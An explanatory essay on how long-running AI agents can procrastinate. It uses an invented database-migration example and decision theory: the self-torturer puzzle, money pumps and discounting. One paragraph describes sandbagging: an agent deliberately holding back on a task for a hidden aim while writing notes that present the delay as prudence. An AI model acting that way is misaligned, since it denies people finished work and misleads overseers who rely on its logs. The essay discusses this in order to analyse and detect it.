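# Procrastination in long-horizon AI agents: how reasonable steps can leave a goal undone

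## What counts as procrastination in an agent

Procrastination ordinarily means putting off something you intend to do, in a way that leaves you worse off. Psychologists and economists developed the idea for people, but a similar pattern can arise in software that works towards a goal over many steps. Suppose a company tells an AI system to move its customer data to a new database and sets no deadline. On the first day the AI tests the copying procedure, and the test passes. On the second day it decides to run another test first, because a corrupted customer record would be expensive and the old database still works. It does the same on the third day. After a month the AI has run thirty tests, all of which passed, and logged a sensible reason for each, but the customer data is still in the old database.

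The AI in this example is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts towards a goal. It consists of a language model (a program trained to produce text) with tools for running commands, and a scaffold, the program that gives the model context, runs its tools, keeps its notes and decides when it stops. Either the model or the scaffold may cause a delay. For example, a scaffold that restarts the model each morning with only a summary of the previous day's tests could cause a delay that the model would not produce otherwise.

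A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every input the agent may receive. A plan is a set of actions for particular times, such as "test today, migrate tomorrow". Every agent has a policy, whether or not it has a plan, and the policy can depart from the plan every day. The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts consequences. A preference is a ranking of one option above another that guides choice, whether or not feelings are involved. Observers usually have to infer a language model's preferences from its choices.

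### Three tests

Philosophers call the general difficulty a dynamic choice problem. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a series of choices can fail to serve one's concerns well even though each choice "seems perfectly well suited" to serving them. One of its examples is a writer who breaks off from an urgent memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents the memo from getting done, but enough seconds do. For an agent, a run of choices is a procrastination-like failure if it meets three conditions:

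1. The step test: each choice is defensible, at the time, by the standard the agent itself uses.
2. The run test: the whole run is foreseeably worse, by that same standard, than another run open to the agent.
3. The news test: nothing the agent learned along the way explains the difference.

Some invented numbers show how the tests apply to the database. Suppose a clean migration is worth 100 points to the agent whichever day it happens, and a failed migration or no migration is worth nothing. The chance of failure is 10 per cent with no tests and 10/(*n* + 1) per cent after *n* tests.

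| Tests before migrating | Chance of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 | 5% | 95 |
| 4 | 2% | 98 |
| 9 | 1% | 99 |
| A new test every day, no migration | – | 0 |

Each morning, "one more test, then migrate tomorrow" is better than "migrate now", because a day's delay loses nothing and the risk falls a little. Each choice therefore passes the step test, provided the agent believes it will migrate tomorrow. The run as a whole also passes the run test, because testing every day forever is worth 0 and migrating at once is worth 90, and the agent could have worked that out on the first morning. The agent received no news, since every test came out as it expected.

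The failure is the policy of testing every day, and the thirty days so far are only a symptom of it. By the agent's own scoring, the month hasn't lost it any points yet, since migrating on day 31 would be worth about 99.7. If each day in the old system also took away a point, the month would have lost the agent 30 points.

In these tests, a run is "open" to the agent if the agent has the ability and permission to take every step in it, even if one could predict that it won't. "Worse by the same standard" describes the run and doesn't settle whether any single choice was irrational, a question on which decision theorists disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes rationality at a time from rationality over time, and allows that an agent may choose wisely at a given moment yet end up following a suboptimal sequence.

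The tests also apply only if the agent has a standard that lasts. If its concerns change so much from day to day that none persist, there is no common standard for judging that the run went badly. For a language-model agent, the natural candidate is the instruction it received, together with the weights on risk, cost and delay implied by its choices. An observer who applies a different standard, such as the company's unstated wish to save on licence fees, may have found a badly specified task rather than procrastination.

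### How this departs from the human definition

Psychologists usually set stricter criteria. Wieber and Gollwitzer, in *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning*, give four: the person is committed to the goal, has the opportunity to act on it, expects to be worse off for delaying, and voluntarily decides to delay. The database agent doesn't meet the third, because it waits each morning in the expectation that it will be better off for waiting a day. *Past Negative Consequences of Unnecessary Delay as a Marker of Procrastination* adds that the delay brings discomfort or other negative consequences, but discomfort is hard to check for in software.

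A definition that required an agent to know that delay was harmful would exclude the cases of most interest here, in which the harm comes from a false expectation about later choices. Some philosophical work supports a looser definition. Sarah Stroud, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that some procrastination does not fit the usual picture of weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgement. Ainslie (2010), in *Procrastination*, describes the procrastinator as taking a course that he or she would avoid if choosing well in advance or looking back. This description applies to AI agents without any claim about what they feel or know when they delay.

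### Delays that are something else

The philosopher Olav Gjelsvik found that definitions of procrastination easily include reasonable postponement, according to a review of the essay collection *The Thief of Time* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Several other conditions produce the same log as procrastination, in which days pass and the goal remains unmet, but they call for different remedies.

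Waiting for useful information is the behaviour most similar to procrastination. Psychologists speak of strategic delay, which *Procrastination, depression and anxiety symptoms in university students* describes as delaying a task because other tasks matter more or because it needs more resources first. Suppose each day in the old database loses the agent one point. The first test raises the expected value of migrating by 5 points and the second by about 1.7, so each is worth a day's delay. The third adds only about 0.8, which is less than the point lost by waiting. It is therefore sensible for the agent to run two tests and then migrate, but running a third is an ordinary mistake by its own standard, unless something else about its preferences or forecasts justifies the test that day.

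In practice, nobody gives the agent these figures, so the boundary is unclear. Ainslie observes that useful preparation, such as assembling the necessary files, can gradually become activity that only lets people credit themselves with working. Running tests before a migration is this kind of preparation. The thirtieth test looks the same as the first in the log but is less useful.

Inability is a different matter again. An agent that cannot write a working migration script may also test for a month. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to separate what a model can do from what it does with its abilities. They measure its skill on the parts of a task, estimate the score it would reach on the whole if it used those skills fully, and compare this with its actual score:

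goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

If acting at random earns 20 points, full use of the model's skills would earn 80 and the model earns 50, the score is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. A weak model can still score 1 by making full use of the skills it has. In the experiments, models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only with noise. Most models estimated a height well when that was the whole task but much worse when it was part of a larger one, often because they took too few measurements. The database agent has the opposite fault, but the comparison would detect either. A low score shows that a model left some of its ability unused but not why, so it cannot by itself establish procrastination.

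Forgetting the goal or failing to notice a chance to act does not count as procrastination. Wieber and Gollwitzer exclude both because the person has not purposefully put anything off. With language models, forgetting can be hard to see from outside. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took points midway through real runs in three simulated environments, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, and replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx". It kept the action history, the current observation and the list of available actions, but removed the earlier reasoning so that it could not reveal the task. Removing the task did not necessarily stop the models from choosing actions. An agent can therefore continue a familiar sequence without a usable statement of its purpose, and the database agent's thirty-first test does not necessarily show that it still holds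 the goal of migrating.

Delay also doesn't count as procrastination when the agent is blocked. An agent without the password to the new system, for example, can't migrate today. *Procrastination Among University Students* likewise excludes delay from causes outside the person's control. But if the agent could ask for the password and puts off asking, it is procrastinating on that smaller task.

The last case is deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers often call sandbagging. The agent could finish but holds back to pursue another aim, such as keeping the old system running. The run goes well by the standard the agent is really using, so sandbagging fails the run test. The log alone may not be enough to detect this, because the agent has good reason to write notes that explain the delay as prudence. Distinguishing sandbagging from procrastination takes evidence about what the agent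 does when the hidden aim is no longer at stake.

### Deferral and abandonment

Procrastination-like failures come in two forms, deferral and abandonment. An agent that defers keeps its goal but puts off pursuing it, as the database agent does. An agent that abandons its goal drops it after doing part of the work, with no new reason to drop it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes agents that repeatedly postpone a task and agents that give up partway to a reward. Both kinds give extra weight to immediate effort and wrongly expect not to do so later.

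The two forms, never starting and stopping partway, do different amounts of harm. Suppose a different version of the agent begins copying at once. The whole job takes 40 points of effort and a finished migration is worth 100, so finishing yields 60 and never starting yields 0. If the agent stops after 24 points of effort and goes back to the old database, it ends at −24, worse than if it had never begun. The reason to continue at that point is that 16 more points of effort would complete a migration worth 100, not that the agent has already put in 24.

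An agent can abandon a goal through choices that are each defensible. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, but they aren't equal either. It is therefore permissible for Abraham to set out for the mountain, and also permissible for him to turn back at its foot. But turning back there is definitely worse than never setting out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son.

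Dropping a goal is often right, and researchers working on the logic of artificial agents have long tried to specify when. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* includes these conditions in its formal account of intention. A common rule in that tradition is that an agent keeps a goal until it achieves it or comes to believe it impossible. Under the news test, an easier alternative or a new instruction can also justify stopping.

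Giving up can also be hard to classify. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a preset height, then let each model try again or quit. They treat trying again as a sign of goal-directedness. But a model may take the collapse as evidence that the next tower will fall too, which gives it a reason to stop. Stopping then counts as abandonment only if that reason is poor by the model's own standard.

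### Three senses of "reasonable"

The claim that each step was reasonable can mean at least three things.

A step may serve the preferences the agent has at that moment even if the agent's preferences, taken together, are inconsistent. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man prefers each imperceptible increase in an electric current because he is paid for it, and he ends up in agony. An agent's discount function, which determines how much weight it gives a reward or cost based on the delay, can likewise make a step attractive today that the agent would have rejected a week earlier.

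A step may rest on a sound forecast. The database agent's choice depends on its belief that it will migrate tomorrow, which is plausible on the first morning. By the thirtieth morning, it has made that prediction 29 times and been wrong every time. If it can read its own log, it has no good reason to make the prediction again, even though it may still prefer just as strongly to migrate after one more test.

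A step may also merely sound sensible in the agent's written reasoning. A model can write "A final integrity check before the switch is prudent," as any careful engineer might, whether or not the sentence reflects a stable preference or a checked forecast.

Evidence from language models often shows procrastination only in that last sense. A clear example is the "idle drift" that Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) found in *CoffeeBench*, a simulated coffee business. One model kept writing coherent, forward-looking assessments while choosing day after day to wait, for reasons that remain unclear. To show that an agent's steps served its preferences, a researcher would need to offer it the same options in varied forms and find that it chose consistently. Showing that the steps rested on a sound forecast would require comparing the agent's predictions about its own conduct with what it then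 did. Everitt and colleagues warn that models can get stuck in a loop when a task has them give the same output many times, so counting measurements does not separate habit from deliberate choice. An agent that runs thirty tests in a row might be stuck in such a loop.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Much of the theory depends on what an agent assumes about its later choices, and it distinguishes three standard types of chooser. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and wrongly assumes that its later choices will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best option given them. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it even when later preferences favour abandoning it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen, who described resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement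 between a person's present self and future selves.

In the version of the example where delay carries no penalty, the naive agent tests forever and gets 0. A sophisticated agent that predicts another test on every later day concludes that waiting means never migrating, so it migrates on the first morning for an expected 90. A resolute agent can decide on four tests, run them, and migrate for 98, even though one more test would again look slightly better on the fifth morning. The sophisticated agent's prediction could be wrong, however, because tomorrow's agent might reason the same way and migrate. In that case, waiting one day is worth 95, which gives today's agent a reason to wait.

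## The self-torturer and cyclic preferences

The database agent goes wrong because each morning it wrongly forecasts that it will migrate the database the next day. An agent whose forecasts are all correct can still end up worse off if its preferences form a cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the best-known example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

A man agrees to carry a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step up adds too little current for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try out and compare any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He then either leaves the dial there for the week or moves it up by one. He may never move it down. Each advance earns him $10,000.

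If he advances every week, he reaches the top setting after about 19 years with $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0, but the rules forbid it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the pain at any one moment need not be very intense to ruin his life, because it never stops.

The argument that makes this a puzzle runs as follows:

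1. At every setting *n* below 1,000, the next setting feels no worse than *n*.
2. At the next setting he has $10,000 more, and nothing else he cares about is different.
3. So, whatever *n* is, he has good reason to prefer setting *n* + 1 to setting *n*.
4. When an agent has two options and reasonably prefers one of them, it is rational to take it.
5. He also has good reason to prefer setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.
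6. Therefore 1,000 rational choices take him to an outcome that he reasonably ranks below his starting point, and he can foresee this in the first week.

The man learns nothing new that would explain the result, since he can try every setting before he begins. His preferences are cyclic because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. They violate transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. Standard decision theory treats transitivity as a requirement of rationality. Some philosophers reject the man's preferences. Quinn thought they were reasonable and instead rejected premise 4, holding that the man should pick a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

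### Do neighbouring settings feel the same?

Premise 1 is the easiest to attack. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, claimed to show where Quinn's argument goes wrong, and Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, build on their work. Voorhoeve and Binmore call the self-torturer Alice and imagine that she visits each setting many times, writing down answers such as "no discomfort", "mild pain" and "great pain". Her answers may vary at a single setting because of random processes in her nervous system, so each setting has a set of probabilities for how it feels. For example, her chance of slight discomfort at any given time might be 18 per cent at setting 10 and 19 per cent at setting 11.

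Two settings feel the same, in this sense, if the probabilities are identical. At least one step must therefore change how Alice feels. If every neighbouring pair felt the same, setting 1 would feel the same as setting 0, which is painless, setting 2 would feel the same as setting 1, and so on, so setting 1,000 would be painless too, but it is agony. This holds even if the steps are made smaller and more numerous.

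Alice could still find no difference between neighbouring settings by comparing them directly, even when comparing each with 0 would reveal one. In one of Voorhoeve and Binmore's examples, she reports "great pain" 51 per cent of the time and "very great pain" 49 per cent of the time when she jumps from 0 to 750. When she jumps from 0 to 751, the percentages reverse. But when she moves back and forth between 750 and 751, she gives each answer half the time at both settings.

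Quinn's defenders can give up the claim that no step increases the pain. In a revised version by the philosopher Erik Carlson, some steps do increase it, but so slightly that $10,000 always seems worth it. White insists that any solution must respect this judgement. If the man had only one choice to make, between two neighbouring settings, he could reasonably take the higher one and the extra money. White thinks that denying this amounts to denying that there is a puzzle.

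Carlson's revised version still works only if the man's comparisons between neighbouring settings don't add up to his comparison between the two ends of the dial. Suppose each $10,000 gives him 1 point of benefit and the top setting causes him 1,500 points of pain. The 1,000 steps then add 1.5 points of pain each on average, so at least one step must add 1.5 points or more, which outweighs the $10,000 he gets for it.

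Money also complicates the case because an extra $10,000 matters less to a multimillionaire than to someone with no savings. A man with consistent preferences might therefore advance for a while and then stop. A philosophy blog post, *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), removes this complication by replacing the money with a short burst of euphoria. Each daily advance gives the man this pleasure and slightly raises his chronic pain for life. If every notch adds the same pleasure and the same pain, an agent that adds them up should take all the notches or none. The intuition that he should take some and then stop therefore needs a different explanation.

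### Judging by similarity

Voorhoeve and Binmore explain the preferences as the product of a common mental shortcut. People who compare options with several features often ignore a feature on which the options are nearly alike and decide on the others. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that this habit can produce cycles. In an example that Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt from Tversky's work, an employer scores three job applicants:

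| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer ignores one-point differences and goes by intelligence when applicants differ by more than one point on both features. X and Y differ by only one point in intelligence, so the employer prefers X, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers Y to Z. But Z is two points above X in intelligence, so the employer prefers Z to X, which makes the preferences cyclic.

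The self-torturer does the same with pain and money. He ignores the small difference in pain between neighbouring settings and takes the money, but the difference between 0 and 1,000 is too large to ignore. Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that this shortcut saves effort and usually does little harm, but they think it is a mistake to rely on it in a situation built to exploit its weakness. When told that their choices formed a cycle, Tversky's subjects typically agreed that they had made a mistake somewhere.

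As a remedy, Alice could put a price on each setting by comparing it with setting 0. She might decide that moving to setting 11 would be as good as receiving $60,000, but that she would pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749. Since every setting gets a single number, the ranking can't contain a cycle. She should order the comparisons so that consecutive settings are far apart, or she may be tempted to ignore the difference in pain again. She can check the ranking by repeating the exercise from a different baseline, such as setting 1,000.

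Portmore reports Quinn's answer to this kind of advice in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*. Telling the man to acquire new preferences invites "bad faith", because the question was what he should do with the preferences he has, and he may be unable to change them. Voorhoeve and Binmore partly agree, conceding that someone who knows that a set of choices forms a cycle may still feel drawn to make them again. The pricing method would show such a person which setting is best without making the next $10,000 any less tempting. Quinn's answer has less force for software, because a designer can sometimes replace the rule an agent uses to compare its options.

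Luke Elson makes a related objection, which Asgeirsson discusses in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. In the sorites paradox, someone reasons that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, and concludes that a single grain is a heap. Elson thinks the self-torturer makes the same kind of error. The early steps are clearly worth $10,000, the late ones clearly aren't, and no sharp line separates them. Asgeirsson objects that Elson's view would make it irrational to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 999, even though the man would be $10,000 richer and couldn't feel the difference. Philosophers can reject the principle about grains without giving up the idea of a heap, but in Quinn's case the corresponding principle follows from the description of the device and the payments. Asgeirsson's objection works only if that description is coherent, which Voorhoeve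 and Binmore deny.

### Can cyclic preferences be rational?

Cycles can also arise without any obvious shortcut. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can't tell similar shades apart. The second box has a visibly nicer blue ball than the first, and the other two colours look the same, so the buyer prefers the second box. The buyer likewise prefers the third box to the second because of its green ball, and the first to the third because of its red one. It is hard to fault the buyer's rule, which is to prefer a box that is visibly better in one respect and looks no different in the others.

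According to Asgeirsson, Quinn thought that rational preference could be cyclic but that the relation "better than" could not. Larry Temkin has questioned the second claim. Most people would say that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts twice as long. Repeating that judgement enough times leads from two years of torture to a very long life with a mild ache. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache must be worse than the torture, yet most people would choose the ache. Temkin concludes that we must give up either transitivity or one of these judgements, and finds the choice difficult.

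The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, introduced the argument. In a version by Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts to offer a new member of staff:

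| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each is more prestigious for only slightly less money. But C pays a lot more than A, so the candidate prefers C to A. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, then $20 to exchange C for B, and then $20 to exchange B for A. The possible results are:

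| Trades accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less $20 |
| 2 | B, less $40 |
| 3 | A, less $60 |

The fees are too small to change the candidate's preferences, so the candidate prefers each result to the one before it. After three trades, however, the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this loss by reasoning backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. Suppose that refusing an offer ends the negotiations. At the third offer, the candidate would accept, preferring A less $60 to B less $40. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A less $60, while refusing it would leave C less $20, which is better. So the candidate would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer thus leads to C less $20, which the candidate prefers to the original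 contract, A. The candidate therefore makes one trade and stops.

Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on agents who look ahead, though he and many other philosophers had once concluded that money pumps work only on short-sighted agents. In this pump, the dean makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. The candidate will accept in the last round, whatever the offer is. Refusing in the second round would therefore leave the candidate one row higher in the table of results, which the candidate likes less than the result of accepting. The same is true in the first round. The candidate accepts all three offers and loses $60, despite having predicted every step correctly.

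This reasoning makes the strong assumption that the candidate would go on trusting his or her own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by using a series in which each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. For example, the dean could make three offers, with the meeting ending as soon as the candidate accepts one. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20, then to exchange A for B without a fee, and finally to exchange A for C without a fee. The candidate would accept C at the third offer, and so would take B at the second to avoid ending up with C. Knowing this, the candidate pays $20 at the first offer to avoid ending up with B, even though refusing all three offers would keep A for nothing.

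Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, even for people who will never meet such a dean, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. Rabinowicz accepts that people with these preferences can be exploited but doubts that this proves them irrational. Someone who expects to be brainwashed tomorrow into doubting something true can reasonably distrust tomorrow's opinion, yet a bookmaker could profit from the change of opinion by offering bets on both days. A belief or preference can therefore have good grounds and still lose its holder money. The ornament buyer seems to have good grounds too, so the pumps are better evidence that cyclic preferences can lose people money than that they are irrational.

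### A series of offers without an exploiter

A money pump requires an exploiter who takes the agent's money and arranges trades that lead back to the start. The self-torturer is harmed without an exploiter or a cycle of trades. He receives the money, the terms are the same every week, and nobody has to know his preferences. The harm comes from the pain he accumulates along the way and from the rule that he can't turn the dial down. If he could pay to go back, the device could work as a money pump, because he might return all $10 million at the top setting to get back to 0 and end up with no money.

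The device does resemble Rabinowicz's persistent dean in one way, because a refusal doesn't end the offers. If the man leaves the dial alone this week, he can still advance next week. Suppose he will receive exactly 1,000 weekly offers and uses backward induction. In the last week he will advance, because he prefers the next setting to the one he is at. Refusing the week before would therefore leave him one setting lower at the end, with $10,000 less and no noticeable relief, so he advances then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week. In the first week he is effectively choosing between ending at 999 and ending at 1,000, and he prefers 1,000.

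Foresight would help the self-torturer if his first refusal ended the offers for good. He would then advance only if he preferred the setting where he expected to stop to his current one, so he could never knowingly finish at a setting he ranked below setting 0. Making stopping final can therefore protect an agent whose preferences remain cyclic.

### What is the agent doing when it takes a step?

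Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, objects to how philosophers describe the outcome rather than to the man's preferences. They usually say that a series of rational choices foreseeably takes him to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with, a description Andreou calls "very misleading". For every setting in a cycle, there is another setting the man prefers. He prefers 0 to 1,000, but he also prefers 1 to 0, so his pairwise preferences alone don't show that 1,000 is a bad place to finish and 1 a good one.

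Andreou's own account adds overall appraisals of the outcomes to these pairwise preferences. A person can judge a life to be terrible, acceptable or very good without comparing it with a life one notch away. On this account, the man fails because he ends up with a life he judges terrible when he could have had one he judges good. The run test in the previous section needs similar appraisals, because an observer can't find that a cyclic agent's run of choices was worse by its own standard without knowing how the agent appraises whole outcomes as well as how it chooses between pairs. These appraisals still don't show where to stop, since no single notch seems to turn an acceptable life into a terrible one.

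Portmore shows that the man can evaluate even the first step in two ways. He could compare staying at 0 with the best result he could still achieve after advancing, such as stopping at 1. In that case he should advance. Or he could compare staying at 0 with what would actually happen if he advanced. If he would continue to 1,000, he should stay at 0. Portmore rejects both comparisons as they stand. He argues that the man should consider only what he could achieve while responding appropriately to his reasons, and that sometimes the man can't advance without responding to them inappropriately.

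White thinks the mistake is to judge each step only against the setting before it. A man who makes no plan, assumes he will stop in time, and ends up at setting 1,000 has broken no resolution, but he has still gone wrong. White therefore proposes that he should advance only if that step could have been part of a plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

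White borrows Carlson's way of identifying reasonable plans. The man should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If his preferences are too unclear for this, he can consider widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he finds that 300 is better than every earlier setting on this list, but 350 is worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. It would be reasonable for him to take 800 and the extra $10,000 if his only choice were between 799 and 800, but it is foolish to make that move as part of a series in which he could have stopped at 300.

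White admits that people don't normally consult plans they never made when deciding, for example, whether to walk the dog or make coffee first. The rule applies only if the agent could foresee the series of choices and knew or should have known that some ways of going through it would be unreasonable, and if nothing relevant has since changed in a way the agent couldn't have foreseen. White argues that the agent is then responsible for the whole course of action, not just the latest step.

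This conflicts with a principle that Gustafsson uses in the money-pump arguments, that only the options an agent can still reach bear on what it should choose now. At setting 300, the man prefers 301 to 300. White's objection to 301 is that it is worse than some lower setting to which the man can no longer return. Someone who thinks lost options are irrelevant will find this objection puzzling. But someone who accepts Gustafsson's principle and takes the man's preferences as given has no obvious grounds for telling him to stop.

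### When the database agent has the same problem

The database agent, as first described, has no cyclic preferences, so it isn't a self-torturer. When delay carries no penalty, migrating after one more test is always slightly better, and never migrating is worst of all. Adding a penalty of one point a day doesn't create a cycle either. Migrating after *n* tests is then worth 100 − 10/(*n* + 1) − *n* points, so the best choice is still to migrate after two tests, as worked out earlier.

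To have the self-torturer's problem, the agent would need to judge by similarity. Suppose it ignores a one-point difference in the loss from delay, but never ignores a reduction in the risk of losing data. It then prefers one test to none, two tests to one and so on without end. The thirtieth test lowers the chance of failure from about 0.33 to 0.32 per cent, which is worth a hundredth of a point, but the delay loses a full point. If the agent instead compares migrating after 30 tests with migrating at once, it can no longer ignore the loss from delay, and it prefers to migrate at once, by 90 points to about 69.7. From the tenth test on, migrating after testing scores lower than migrating at once.

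The other conditions are easy to meet. The agent can't recover the days it has spent, just as the self-torturer can't turn back the dial, and it can run another test every morning without anyone offering one. The database agent is worse off in one way, because it has to act in order to stop, and its tests are worth nothing until it migrates. The self-torturer can stop by doing nothing and keep the money he has earned so far.

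A false forecast could produce the same thirty days of testing, so we can't tell from the log which problem the agent has. A researcher could find out by asking the agent to compare migrations that are certain to happen on particular days, so that its predictions about its own behaviour don't matter. If it prefers day 2 to day 1, day 3 to day 2 and so on up to day 31, but also prefers day 1 to day 31, its preferences are cyclic. If its first choice is to migrate on day 3, after two tests, but it keeps testing anyway, something else is causing the delay, perhaps what it expects to do tomorrow.

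## Discounting, reversed preferences and multi-step tasks

An agent can prefer migrating on day 3 to every other option, have no cyclic preferences, and still be testing on day 30. This can happen if the weight it gives to work depends on how soon the work must be done. On day 1, the work of migrating is two days away and counts for little. On day 3, the same work is immediate and counts for more, so the agent puts it off again, although it has learned nothing new about the database.

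Economists model this with a discount function. Three are in common use. If *t* is the number of days until a reward or cost arrives, its weight is:

- geometric (also called exponential): γ^*t*, with γ between 0 and 1
- hyperbolic: 1/(1 + κ*t*), with κ above 0
- quasi-hyperbolic: 1 if *t* = 0, and βδ^*t* for any later day, with β and δ no greater than 1

Geometric discounting removes the same proportion of the remaining weight with each extra day of delay, while hyperbolic discounting removes a larger proportion at first. With κ = 0.2, the first day of waiting removes 17 per cent of the remaining weight and the thirty-first removes less than 3 per cent. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting confines this unevenness to the step from "now" to "later". An agent with β below 1 has a present bias. Halving the weight of everything later ranks options the same way as doubling the weight of everything present,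 so many economists instead multiply present costs by *b* = 1/β, which is 2 when β is 0.5.

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A month later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this example to show that plans can change although the options stay the same. The three functions value the sums as follows:

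| Discount function | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days | $100 today | $110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 50 | 55 | 100 | 55 |

The geometric agent prefers the $110 both times. A less patient one, with γ = 0.9, would prefer the $100 both times. The other two agents intend to wait for the extra $10 but then take the $100.

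### When a plan stays the best one

Time consistency is the property that a plan judged best now is still judged best later, if nothing new has been learned. Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for it. Write *d*(*k*, *t*) for the weight that the agent, at time *k*, places on a reward arriving at time *t*. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each later time *k*, there is a positive number α(*k*) such that

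*d*(*k*, *t*) = α(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onwards.

The agent's ranking of plans stays the same exactly when the weights it uses at any later time are a positive multiple of the original ones. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if the weights on two dates change in different proportions, we can choose a reward for each date so that the agent prefers one at the start and the other later. The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table fails this condition. At the start it gives both dates a weight of 0.5, but when the first date arrives, that date's weight has doubled to 1 and the other is still 0.5.

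If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that meets the condition. The economist Robert Strotz proved this in the 1950s for agents that can act at any moment, and Lattimore and Hutter derive it for agents that act in steps. When weights depend only on the delay, the agent gives day 3 the same weight on day 2 as it gave day 2 on day 1. The condition requires this to be a multiple of the weight it gave day 3 on day 1, with the same multiple for every future day, so each day's weight must be the same fraction of the previous day's.

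Other consistent rules exist if the weights can depend on the date. An agent that counts every reward up to a fixed final day and none afterwards is consistent, but one that counts rewards a fixed number of steps ahead is not, because its window moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that considers only the current step and the next, and can stop at any time for a reward that rises towards 1. At the first step, it plans to stop at the second for a reward of 2/3. At the second, it sees that stopping at the third would earn 3/4, so it continues. It makes the same choice at every step, so it never stops and earns nothing.

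Lattimore and Hutter show that a slightly inconsistent agent can lose only a limited amount. They bound its regret, the value it loses as judged by its preferences at the first step, by adding up the changes in its discount weights from each step to the next. For quasi-hyperbolic weights with δ = 1, every step adds 1 − β to the bound. If β is 0.99 and the largest reward available at any step is 1, the bound over 30 steps is about 0.3. Because the bound grows with each step, a bias that hardly affects one decision can still matter in a long task.

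### How a small bias causes a long delay

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells a story about the economist George Akerlof, who had a package to send. Each day other things seemed more pressing, and he resolved to send it the next day. Months passed before a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), Akerlof concluded from this that a series of decisions can do great harm even though each one does very little.

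The same can happen to the database agent without any tests. Suppose that migrating takes 10 points of effort whenever the agent does it, each day of delay takes 1 point, and the agent counts today's points double. Migrating today counts as 2 × 10 = 20 points. Waiting a day counts as 2 × 1 for today's delay plus 10 for tomorrow's work, or 12 points. A naive agent therefore waits, expecting to migrate tomorrow. The next day the figures are the same, and it waits again. If it has to migrate after 30 days of delay, the total is 30 + 10 = 40 points instead of 10.

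If the naive agent loses *c* points by doing the task and *x* points for each day of delay, it waits whenever *bc* is greater than *bx* + *c*. With *c* = 10 and *x* = 1, it waits if *b* is above 1.11. A smaller daily loss lets a smaller bias keep the agent waiting. With *x* = 0.1, a *b* of 1.02 is enough, and an agent that waited 1,000 days before doing the task would lose 110 points in total instead of 10.

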